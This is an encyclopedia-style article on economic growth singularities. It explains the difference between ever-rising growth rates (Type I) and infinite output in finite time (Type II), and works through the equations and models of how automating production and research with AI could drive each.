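# Economic singularities: rising growth rates versus infinite output in finite time

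## Economic growth and the two meanings of a singularity

In growth economics, a singularity is a hypothetical episode in which the growth of output speeds up without limit. Economists use the word for two different outcomes. In the first, the growth rate rises forever but is finite on any given date. In the second, output itself becomes infinite on a definite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones called these Type I and Type II growth explosions in a 2017 working paper, and kept the definitions in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Some writers also use "singularity" for a single rise to a faster but steady growth rate, which fits neither definition.

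### Output and what goes into it

Output, Y, is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It is usually measured by gross domestic product for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. The growth rate is the change in output over a year divided by the level of output, or (dY/dt)/Y. An economy that produces 100 this year and 102 next year has grown by 2%. If the growth rate stays constant, growth is exponential and output doubles at regular intervals. At modest rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so output doubles in about 35 years at 2% and 7 years at 10%.

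A production function is an equation that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. The simplest useful one has capital, K (the machines, buildings and computers that people have made in order to produce other things), labour, L, and ideas, A, meaning the stock of designs, methods and know-how. The goods equation combines them as

Y = A^ν·K^α·L^(1−α)

The exponent ν measures how much ideas affect output. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Following a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, Aghion and colleagues interpret it as the share of production tasks done by capital rather than people. In competitive markets, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third.

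Capital is an accumulable input, meaning it grows when output grows, because people save part of each year's output and turn it into new machines. Population was once accumulable too, when more food meant more surviving children. Now that birth rates have fallen, extra output no longer brings extra workers.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review of models of AI and growth, imagine doubling the Earth, with all its workers and machines, which would presumably double output. Economists therefore assume constant returns to capital and labour together, which is why α and 1−α add up to 1. With α at one third, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 26%. Each further doubling adds the same 26%, so in this equation saving alone cannot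 sustain a steady growth rate.

Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by many people at once. Any number of workshops can build from the same drawing of a lathe, for example. The second Earth in the thought experiment could therefore reuse existing ideas, and copying the workers and machines would be enough to double output. If its ideas were also twice as good, and ν were 1, output would rise fourfold. Economists call this increasing returns. The argument goes back to a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, and Aghion and colleagues base their Type II case on it.

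Output depends as much on how easily one input can replace another as on the quantities of the inputs. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise its relative quantity by ε%. In Trammell and Korinek's example, left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero. A factory with a million left shoes and ten right ones has only ten pairs to sell, even if left shoes become cheaper. When ε is below 1, every input is essential, and increasing one while another stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. When ε is above 1, the plentiful input can produce output on its own.

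The goods equation has ε = 1, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas. Output then needs some capital and some labour, but more capital can always raise it. Economists like this form partly for its convenience. Trammell and Korinek point to studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour well below 1. By that evidence, the equation overstates how much adding machines can raise output.

### Where ideas come from

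If ideas drive output, a theory of growth has to explain what drives ideas. The research equation gives the flow of new ideas:

dA/dt = K^b·S^λ·A^φ

Here S is the number of human researchers, and K is the capital that helps them, such as instruments and computers. The exponent b is the share of research tasks that capital does. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. It is below 1 if twice as many people find fewer than twice as many ideas, for instance because two teams pursue the same result.

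The exponent φ is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, and it can have either sign. Old ideas can serve as tools, as the microscope did for biology, and then φ is positive. But earlier researchers may also have taken the easy finds, which pushes φ down and possibly below zero. Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns it into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = K^b·S^λ / A^β, where β = 1−φ

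If β is above zero, the growth rate of ideas falls as the stock of ideas grows, unless research inputs grow fast enough to compensate. So β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Together the equations describe a feedback loop. Ideas raise output, savings turn part of the output into capital, and capital does part of the research that yields more ideas. The exponents determine whether growth slows toward zero, settles at a steady rate or accelerates.

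### Type I, Type II and the step increase

Economists have built most growth models to reproduce steady growth, because output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. Aghion and colleagues name two departures from this pattern. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates "increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time". In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Growth that speeds up from 2% to 10% a year and then levels off is not Type I, because its rate is bounded. Even constant growth of a thousand percent a year is not Type II, because output stays finite at every point in time. Superexponential growth is a looser term for any path on which the growth rate rises over time, including both types of explosion.

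Doubling times make the difference easier to see. The table shows them for four imaginary economies that each take 35 years to double their output for the first time.

| Path | Years taken by the first four doublings | Years until the tenth doubling is complete | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at 2% | 35, 35, 35, 35 | 350 | Growth stays at 2% |
| Step increase to 4% | 35, 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 | 193 | Growth stays at 4% |
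| Type I: the nth doubling takes 35/n years | 35, 17.5, 11.7, 8.8 | 103 | Growth rises for ever; output is finite on every date |
| Type II: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 35, 17.5, 8.8, 4.4 | Just under 70 | Output is infinite in year 70 |

On both explosive paths the doubling times shrink towards zero. On the Type I path they still add up to an unlimited span, and the millionth doubling comes after about 500 years. On the Type II path they add up to only 70 years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that period. In the table, the first two doublings take 52 years and come at the same times on the step-increase path and both explosive paths. An observer who had only those two doublings to go on could not tell which path the economy was on.

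Trammell and Korinek list four effects that AI could have on the growth rate. AI could lower it, raise it permanently, or set off an explosion of Type I or Type II. It could lower growth by, for example, making inventions so easy to copy that inventing is no longer profitable. Their example of a permanent rise, or step increase, is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. In this classification, even the largest economic change in recorded history was a step increase, at least if one treats it as a single event with steady growth on either side.

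In a later version of the same review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) sorted 25 scenarios from the literature by their effect on growth. Eleven are step increases, five are Type I explosions and four are Type II. The other five lower the growth rate, shift the level of output once, or change nothing in the long run. All four Type II cases come from models in which the economy produces its own technology, through research or experience in production. The counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because they reflect which models economists have chosen to write down.

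Nobody in this literature expects output to actually become infinite. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules this out, along with eternal growth at a constant rate. They treat the definitions as benchmarks that an economy might approximately follow until land, energy or some other limit begins to constrain growth.

### Who has meant what by the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. In the obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam recorded no equation or date. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would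 also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and the explosion would follow.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) joined the two. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described it as a point where existing models of the world must be discarded. This is a claim about the limits of prediction, and a large enough step increase would satisfy it. Economists were slow to take up the subject, according to the World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. When they did, they found writers predicting dates for the singularity without agreeing on what would happen then. Some meant the start of a new regime of rising growth, and others meant the moment when output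 becomes infinite.

Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, as expecting Type I. Their reading of Vinge is the weaker of the two. He wrote that intelligent machines would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and infinitely many such steps could fit into a finite time if the intervals shrank fast enough. But he also called the process an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. According to the blog essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Vinge did not explore a mathematical singularity at all.

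Kurzweil was more explicit. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote that, strictly speaking, growth rates "will still be finite", however steep they look to the people living through them. That excludes Type II. It does not quite establish Type I, because much of his argument concerns exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* also points out that an exponential function has no singularity. The Type I reading depends on Kurzweil's further claim that the pace of technical change is itself accelerating. Both men were also writing about intelligence and technology, and whether output would follow is a separate question.

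Economists are no more consistent in how they use the word. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses it for a sharp acceleration of growth once computing and AI cross some threshold, and concludes from a set of tests that this is not near. In Trammell and Korinek's classification, his scenarios are either a step increase or a Type I explosion, depending on whether the technology embodied in capital keeps improving. A 2017 model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray has a "von Neumann singularity condition", which is met when robots can produce more robots than the work uses up. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of the model, an economy that meets this condition settles into growth at a constant rate. A "singularity" condition therefore leads only to a step increase, so it is understandable that Trammell and Korinek mostly avoid the word.

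Forecasters tend to use a numerical threshold instead. In the literature that includes Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, growth is "explosive" when GWP rises by more than about 30% a year, fast enough to double in under three years. The threshold is useful for bets and surveys, but it does not separate the types. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheaper than workers, and stays there. This is both explosive growth and a step increase. Conversely, an economy whose growth rate started at 2% and rose by one percentage point every decade, without end, would be in a Type I explosion from the start but would take 280 years to reach 30%.

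## The equations that separate rising growth from infinite output

Whether accelerating growth ends in infinite output depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Economists study this with an equation in one variable:

dx/dt = s·x^(1+B)

Here x is output, or a stock that grows with it, such as capital or ideas, and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = s·x^B, so B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. With B = 0.5, an economy that becomes four times as large grows twice as fast.

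Real economies have several stocks that feed on one another, which a single equation leaves out. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) shows that this simplification matters little near an explosion. If every input depends on output and the system explodes, all the inputs that explode do so at the same moment, and each comes to follow roughly the one-variable equation. Aghion and colleagues first solve this equation, then use it to show that their two-variable system of capital and ideas explodes.

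### Solving the equation

To solve the equation, put everything that involves x on one side:

x^(−1−B) dx = s dt

Then add up both sides from the start, when x equals x0, to a later time t:

(x0^(−B) − x^(−B))/B = s·t

The starting growth rate is g0 = s·x0^B. Using it to replace s and rearranging gives the size of the economy and its growth rate at every date:

x(t) = x0·(1 − B·g0·t)^(−1/B)

g(t) = g0/(1 − B·g0·t)

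If B is negative, the expression in brackets gets larger over time and the growth rate falls towards zero, though output still rises without limit. Starting from 2% growth with B = −0.5, an economy quadruples in 100 years, and its growth rate halves to 1% over the same period.

The formula does not work when B is zero, because it would divide by zero. In that case, the original equation reduces to dx/dt = s·x, so growth is exponential and output is x0·e^(g0·t). At 2% a year, output rises 7.4-fold in a century.

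If B is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks, and it reaches zero at the date

T = 1/(B·g0)

Output is infinite at that date, so this is a Type II explosion. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. The growth rate at any moment is 1/B divided by the time remaining. With B = 0.5, it is 2% when 100 years remain, 20% when ten remain and 200% when one remains.

Type I does not appear in this list because, when the growth rate is a power of the economy's size, any acceleration leads to infinite output in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that improve their successors, Ord (2026) objects that this result comes from the choice of formula. Economists use powers because they are convenient and flexible, but other formulas allow growth to accelerate forever while output remains finite at every date.

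### A test for any equation

The general form is dx/dt = f(x), where f can be any positive function of size. An economy of size x needs dx/f(x) years to grow by a further small amount dx. Adding up these times from the starting size to infinity gives the total time needed:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to infinity

Output becomes infinite at T if the integral is finite, a requirement called the Osgood condition. Otherwise, the economy eventually passes every finite size but never reaches infinity. For f(x) = s·x^(1+B) with positive B, the integral equals 1/(B·g0), the same date as before.

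The test can be used without solving the equation, as Cook (2024) points out in *Blow up in finite time*. If the integral is too hard to calculate exactly, an upper or lower bound on its value is also a bound on the date. Simulation is a poor substitute, because a numerical method may return a meaningless finite number for output at a date after T. The test requires that growth depend only on size, not separately on time, and that f stay positive at every size above the starting one, because an economy that stops growing at some size never gets past it.

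Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s founded modern growth theory, applied the test to capital in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He considered an economy with a fixed workforce that invests a constant share of its output. Some forms of increasing returns leave the integral infinite, and Type I growth occurs under those forms. Solow notes these forms in a footnote, correcting his main text's suggestion that capital becomes infinite in finite time whenever output per unit of capital rises with the capital stock.

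### The boundary between the types

The standard example is dx/dt = x·ln x, in which the growth rate equals the natural logarithm of size. If u = ln x, the growth rate of x is du/dt, so the equation becomes du/dt = u. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, which makes this a Type I explosion, and size follows a double exponential, x = x0^(e^t).

Squaring the logarithm gives dx/dt = x·(ln x)^2. Substituting u = ln x turns this into du/dt = u^2, the one-variable equation with B = 1, so u and x both become infinite at time 1/ln x0. This is a Type II explosion, even though the growth rate rises more slowly than any positive power of x once x is large enough.

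In *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, Grosjean and Huillet (2016) solve the equation for every power of the logarithm and find that output becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the power is greater than 1. Powers between 0 and 1 give milder Type I explosions. With a power of one half, for example, the growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year.

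Equations can come even closer to the border without producing a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, included the logarithm of the logarithm as a further factor and got a triple exponential. Including another nested logarithm gave a quadruple exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 brought the singularity back, at a later date the closer the power was to 1.

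Whether a real process could lie in this narrow zone is open to dispute. Ord suggests that one could if researchers all benefit a little from each other's work, so that each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Total progress would then follow x·ln x. He adds that duplicated effort, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push the process out of the zone. Ord also notes that Kurzweil preferred the x·ln x formula in 2003 because it avoids infinity, which supports the Type I reading of Kurzweil's forecast.

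In the study of population history, the choice of formula has already determined whether a model produces a singularity. In 1988 the economist and demographer Ronald Lee modelled a world in which a larger population speeds up technology and better technology supports a larger population. He made both growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Roodman explains that this produces a double exponential, which can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Kremer (1993) built a similar model but used powers instead of logarithms, which does produce a singularity. The two models describe much the same economic process but differ in how growth behaves in economies far larger than any on record.

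### Two economies compared

The table follows two imaginary economies that both start with output of 1 and growth of 2% a year. Path 1 obeys dx/dt = 0.02·x^1.5, so B is 0.5 and output becomes infinite in year 100. Path 2 obeys dx/dt = 0.02·x·(1 + ln x), a version of the double exponential. Its growth rate is 2%·e^(0.02t), which doubles about every 35 years. Aghion and colleagues find the same exponential rise in growth rates when technology improves steadily and machines do all the work of producing goods. The table gives growth rates at the exact date shown.

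| Year | Path 1 (Type II): growth | Path 1: output | Path 2 (Type I): growth | Path 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 5.4% | 5.6 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 12% | 156 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 14.5% | 514 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite | 14.8% | 595 |

Path 1, the economy heading for infinite output, has a lower growth rate than Path 2 for about 80 years and lower output for more than 93. Solow distinguished a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". In the table, this difference is visible only in the last decade, when Path 1's output grows a hundredfold between years 90 and 99.

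With perfect data, someone could still tell these two paths apart by year 50, when one is growing at 4% and the other at 5.4%. But Type I paths can accelerate at any pace, and some match Path 1 much more closely. For example, a growth rate of 2%·e^(0.014t) stays within 0.2 percentage points of Path 1's for the first 50 years. An ordinary recession changes annual growth by far more than that, and so do many revisions to official statistics. Output in year 50 is 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 4 times on Path 1. Yet in year 100 this economy is growing at about 8% and has 79 times its original output, while output on Path 1 is infinite.

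Better statistics would not fully solve the problem, because the integral runs to infinity and its value depends on how growth responds at sizes the economy has not yet reached. Ord concludes that, without a strong assumption about the formula, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He still counts increasing returns as some evidence for one, which seems right. A measured B above zero shows that growth has been accelerating, but it is much weaker evidence that output would become infinite at a finite date.

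### How the date depends on B

Even if the power formula is correct, the date of infinite output is hard to pin down, because B appears in the denominator of 1/(B·g0). Starting from 2% growth, the date is 100 years away if B is 0.5, 200 years away if B is 0.25 and 1,000 years away if B is 0.05, and output never becomes infinite if B is zero. An estimate of 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.05 therefore allows any date between 333 and 1,000 years from now.

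Solow used this sensitivity to criticize a group of growth models popular at the time, which produced steady growth by assuming exactly constant returns to capital (B = 0). He asked what would happen if B were 0.05. A 20% increase in capital would then raise output by about 21%, a difference from constant returns that he thought might be "empirically undetectable". Output would become infinite in about 200 years if a tenth of it were invested and the capital stock were initially worth one year's output.

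The figure of 200 years depends on a small capital stock. If capital were worth three years' output, which is closer to the usual estimate for rich countries, the same formula would give 600 years. Solow's main point still holds. On his assumptions, putting the date a million years away would require a B of about 0.00001, which no data could distinguish from zero. A model that needs B to be exactly zero is therefore fragile, because growth dies away if B is slightly negative and explodes if it is slightly positive.

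The same problem affects estimates from history. Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to estimates of GWP. Using figures for every tenth year after 1950 instead of annual ones raised B from 0.52 to 0.63 and moved the median explosion year from 2060 to 2041.

### Depreciation and delays

Machines wear out and knowledge can be lost, so it is natural to ask whether such losses prevent an explosion. If a constant share δ of the stock disappears each year, the equation becomes

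dx/dt = s·x^(1+B) − δ·x

The growth rate is now s·x^B − δ. If B is positive, the first term rises as the economy grows, while the loss rate δ stays constant. Once the first term is larger, the economy grows, which widens the gap. The two terms are equal when x = (δ/s)^(1/B). An economy smaller than this shrinks, and a larger one still reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman proves this by rewriting the equation in terms of x^(−B), which makes it linear.

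In Path 1, a 1% annual loss cuts initial growth from 2% to 1% and delays the explosion from year 100 to about year 139. A 1.9% loss delays it to about year 315. With a loss of exactly 2%, the economy stays the same size, and with a 3% loss it shrinks. An economy that started more than 2.25 times as large would still explode with a 3% loss.

The effect is reversed if the starting point is observed growth, which is what remains after losses. Writing g0 for that observed rate, the date is

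T = ln(1 + δ/g0)/(B·δ)

With observed growth of 2%, a B of 0.5 and a 5% annual loss to depreciation, the explosion comes after about 50 years, half the time the simpler formula gives. It comes sooner because growth before losses is 7%, and that larger rate is the one that rises with the size of the economy. Depreciation can keep a small economy from growing, but it does not prevent the explosion in one that is already growing.

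Delays are a more serious obstacle. The equations so far assume that each gain immediately helps produce the next, but a better machine must be designed and built before it can contribute. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, however short, output cannot become infinite in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The equation dx/dt = x^2, which normally gives a Type II explosion, gives double exponential growth when the gains arrive in rounds of equal length.

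For a Type II explosion, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. As with doubling times, halving at every step is fast enough, but shrinking in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 is not. Ord thinks rounds of AI research are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short, because some involve training a new model or building new chip-making equipment. If rounds reach a minimum length and each one adds the same percentage, the growth rate rises for a while and then stays constant, which is a step increase.

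## Automating the production of goods

The equations that lead to ever-faster growth assume that every input grows with output. The number of machines does, but the workforce no longer does, which limits growth. Automation weakens this limit by letting machines do tasks that once needed people. How much this raises growth depends mainly on whether any essential task still needs people and whether machines keep getting better.

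### Production as a set of tasks

Economists usually start from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In his model, output comes from a long list of tasks. People can do any of them, and machines can do those for which somebody has invented a suitable machine. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and machines do four of them. Firms spread their capital evenly over those four and their workers evenly over the other six, so

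Y = A·(K/4)^0.4·(L/6)^0.6

The 4 and the 6 only rescale the result. Dropping them leaves the goods equation with α = 0.4 and ν, the effect of ideas on output, set to 1. If machines take over a fifth task, α rises to 0.5.

An invention raises α only once firms use it, and they use it only if the machine costs less than the workers it replaces. In the 1998 model, only countries with high productivity adopt the new machines, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006) explains growth itself by this same choice between machines and workers. When firms automate one task, they produce more of it, which makes workers in the remaining tasks more valuable and raises their wages. Higher wages then make the next machine worth buying. If general productivity is too low, wages stop rising before that point and growth stops.

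### Growth when machines do some of the tasks

Let A grow at a constant rate g. The growth of output is then

growth of Y = g + α·(growth of K) + (1−α)·(growth of L)

If people save a constant share of output, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output. Whenever capital grows faster than that, saving becomes smaller relative to the capital stock and capital slows down. The reverse happens when it grows more slowly. Replacing the growth of K with the growth of Y and rearranging gives

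growth of output per person = g/(1−α)

Dividing by 1−α accounts for a chain of effects. A 1% improvement in ideas first raises output by 1%. People save part of the extra output until capital is also 1% larger, which raises output by a further α%. That leads to more capital, which adds another α²%, and so on. The total increase in output, in percent, is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α).

With g at 1.2%, output per person grows by 2% a year if machines do 40% of the tasks, 4% if they do 70%, 12% if they do 90% and 120% if they do 99%. Each rate is constant as long as the share of tasks is fixed, so an economy that moves from 40% to 90% and stays there has a one-time increase in its growth rate. Its output per person then doubles every six years, but its growth doesn't accelerate further.

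The growth rate keeps rising only if α keeps getting closer to 1. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year. Some tasks always remain for people, but if A also keeps rising, the growth rate increases without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

The formula fits the past poorly. As Aghion and colleagues point out, automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have risen. In the United States, neither did for most of the twentieth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep α roughly constant.

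Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can protect labour for ever. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. This is a good argument about where automation could end, but it doesn't establish when. They also warn that counting how many of today's tasks machines can do may make full automation look much closer than it is, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing.

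### Growth when machines do every task

When α reaches 1, labour drops out of the goods equation:

Y = A·K

A is now the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If the output is machines, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. Economists call this an AK model.

If people save a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s·A − δ. Output grows because there is more capital and because each unit produces more:

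growth of Y = g + s·A − δ

When people still did some tasks, steady improvement in A produced steady growth. Once every task is automated, the growth rate itself depends on A, so it rises exponentially as A does. The result is a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate eventually passes any limit but stays finite on every date, because A does.

Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, output starts at a third of the capital stock and g is again 1.2%. Then s·A is 6.7%, and growth starts at 1.2 + 6.7 − 5, or about 2.9%. A doubles every 58 years, so growth rises to about 9.5% after 58 years, when s·A is 13.3%, and to about 23% after 116. It passes 30%, the forecasters' threshold for explosive growth, after about 135 years. Output is 29 times its starting level after 58 years and more than 200,000 times that level after 116. At a steady 2.9%, it would be only 28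 times that level by then.

Aghion and colleagues give the growth rate as g + s·A, leaving out δ. In this example, their formula would put growth at 7.9% on the first day instead of 2.9%. The gap stays at five percentage points, so it matters less as growth rises. At the start, though, 7.9% would be a dramatic change, while people might hardly notice 2.9%. If people saved only 10% of output, the economy would shrink for the first 11 years, until A had improved enough to outweigh the wear on machines.

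### What the Type I result depends on

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. If A stops improving once machines do everything, growth is constant at s·A − δ, which is 1.7% with the figures above. That is less than the 2% the economy grew at when machines did 40% of the tasks and ideas were still improving. To grow at 10% without new ideas, the economy would need machines that produced three quarters of their own value each year instead of a third.

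Zeira's 2006 model is similar. General productivity never changes, and the hardest tasks need ever more expensive machines. If the economy is productive enough, firms keep automating forever, the return on capital never falls below a certain level, and growth settles at a constant rate.

The improvement also has to be in machines rather than workers. Until now, most technical progress has made workers more productive, which is of little use in an economy that can produce goods without them. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to redirect their research towards better machines, because machines would then be the plentiful input and labour would no longer limit output.

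Growth also depends on saving. In the example, raising the saving rate from 20% to 40% would raise growth as much as waiting 58 years for A to double. As machines improve, the return on savings rises, and people might respond by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. It could do so only if people's reluctance to postpone consumption grew without limit as they became richer.

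The effect of automation on output also depends on who saves. In a 2012 model by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, young people save half their wages and old people spend everything they have. Better robots lower wages, so the young invest less, and after a brief rise output falls below its original level. This shows that automation can reduce output, but probably not that it will. People who live mainly off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, so shifting income to capital owners should raise investment.

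The explosion is Type I because A improves at its own pace, however large the economy becomes. If a larger economy also improves A faster, the result can be Type II. This doesn't require research, since firms also learn by producing. Trammell and Korinek describe a version of this idea based on Hanson's work, in which

(dA/dt)/A = θ·Y^λ / A^β

Here θ is a positive constant, λ measures how much experience in production helps firms find new ideas, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose machines do all the work and the capital stock is growing. Each improvement in A then makes capital grow faster, and the extra output speeds up the next improvement. However large β is, the growth rate of A eventually rises at least in proportion to A, as in the one-variable equation with B = 1. Output therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, which is later when β is higher.

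In this model, a Type II explosion can happen even if people keep some of the tasks. If ideas improve machines but not workers, it happens whenever α, the share of tasks that machines do, is greater than β/(β+λ). With β at 3 and λ at 1, machines would have to do more than 75% of the tasks. With a growing population, growth would settle at a constant rate if α were below the threshold, and there would be a Type I explosion if α were exactly at it.

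### When the economy can do without human tasks

So far we have assumed that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 1, so output needs at least a little of every task. If ε is above 1, machines can drive growth without doing every task, because the tasks left to people are useful but not essential.

For ε = 2, output takes a simple form. Let E stand for effective labour, meaning the number of workers multiplied by how productive each one is:

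Y = (√(A·K) + √E)² = A·K + 2·√(A·K·E) + E

The first term is the output of the AK economy, which would remain even if nobody worked. As capital accumulates, this term comes to make up nearly all of output, and output per unit of capital falls towards A rather than zero.

The table compares this economy with one where machines are perfect substitutes for people, so output is A·K + E. Effective labour is fixed at 1 in both economies, and the wage is what one unit of it earns in a competitive market.

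| A·K | Output, ε = 2 | Labour's share | Wage | Output, perfect substitutes | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 121 | 9% | 11 | 101 | 1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 1% | 101 | 10,001 | 0.01% | 1 |

Trammell and Korinek express the effect on growth as a switch between two rates. One is s·A, the rate at which capital can grow if depreciation is ignored, and the other is the growth rate of effective labour. Output grows at the slower rate when ε is below 1 and at the faster rate when ε is above 1. The switch can produce a step increase in growth if A is constant, and it produces a Type I explosion if A keeps improving. With the figures used earlier, capital can grow by only 1.7% a year after depreciation, so if effective labour were growing at 2%, the switch would raise growth only from 1.7% to 2% until machines improved.

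Most evidence puts the elasticity between capital and labour at or below 1 today, so this case describes a possible future. Nordhaus considers substitutability the key to whether growth could take off. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when ε is below 1, the remaining human tasks hold back output, and growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of them.

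Machines may become close substitutes for people without a sudden technical breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can already do all human work but cost too much to be worth building. As the economy accumulates ordinary equipment, workers become scarcer relative to it and their wages rise, until a robot is the cheaper choice. If equipment earns a third of income, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. For a robot costing $1 million, the threshold is $500,000. If the robot cost ten times as much, an economy whose capital per worker grew by 2% a year would reach the threshold about 115 years later.

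From then on, firms can use either robots or people for the same work, and the economy behaves like the AK economy. On this argument, ordinary growth eventually leads to full automation, even if robots never get cheaper. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that machines can be built to do every human task at some price. If even one essential task can't be automated at any price, higher wages will not bring full automation.

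### Wages and labour's share of income

The published abstract of Trammell and Korinek's survey describes much faster growth and a much lower labour share as robust results of fully automating production. In the 2025 revision, when capital and labour are close substitutes and machines keep improving, growth is double-exponential and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The one exception requires ε to be exactly 1 in part of the economy. If machines can build more machines without human help but consumer goods still require labour, growth explodes while labour keeps a constant share of income, set by the exponents in the goods equation.

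Wages are harder to predict, because workers receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages rise rapidly along with output, as in the left half of the table. If they are perfect substitutes, better machines don't affect wages.

Wages can also fall when robots improve, because owners of capital may build more robots and stop investing in the equipment that makes human workers productive. In Trammell and Korinek's example, if equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only when workers' own productivity improves more than half as fast as the robots'.

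## Automating research

Once machines make all the goods, growth depends on how fast the machines improve. If machines also do research, the feedback between ideas and capital can make output infinite in finite time. In some cases, this can happen while people still do part of the work in both factories and laboratories.

### Research done only by people

When machines do no research, b is zero and ideas grow at the rate

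g = S^λ/A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers, S, grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)·g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/(1−φ)

The formula comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors. Economists call growth of this kind semi-endogenous. Research produces it, but sustaining it takes a rising number of researchers, and the model doesn't explain that rise. With λ at 1 and 2% more researchers every year, ideas improve by 4% a year if φ is 0.5, by 2% if φ is zero and by 1% if φ is −1.

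Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up discovery only temporarily. The easier ideas are used up sooner, and growth returns to its old rate, but the stock of ideas, A, stays permanently larger than it would have been. If the number of researchers stops growing, ideas still accumulate, but ever more slowly. In that case, with φ at −1, each doubling of A takes four times as long as the one before.

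These results require φ to be below 1. If φ were exactly 1, a constant number of researchers would sustain constant growth, and a growing number would cause a Type I explosion. If φ were above 1, even a constant number would cause a Type II explosion. Trammell and Korinek rule out both cases for the past, because the number of researchers has grown enormously while the growth rate of technology has not risen.

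Trammell (2023) points out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* that even slowing research can cause an explosion if machines make all the goods. With a constant number of researchers, the percentage growth of ideas falls towards zero, but the level of ideas still rises without limit. The growth rate of output in the fully automated economy depends on that level, so it also rises without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

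### Machines take over some research tasks

Aghion and colleagues study a case in which machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining research tasks every year. They assume that producing goods takes only labour and ideas, so Y = A·L, and that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1. This makes every research task essential, so as machines become plentiful, the tasks left to people limit the pace of discovery.

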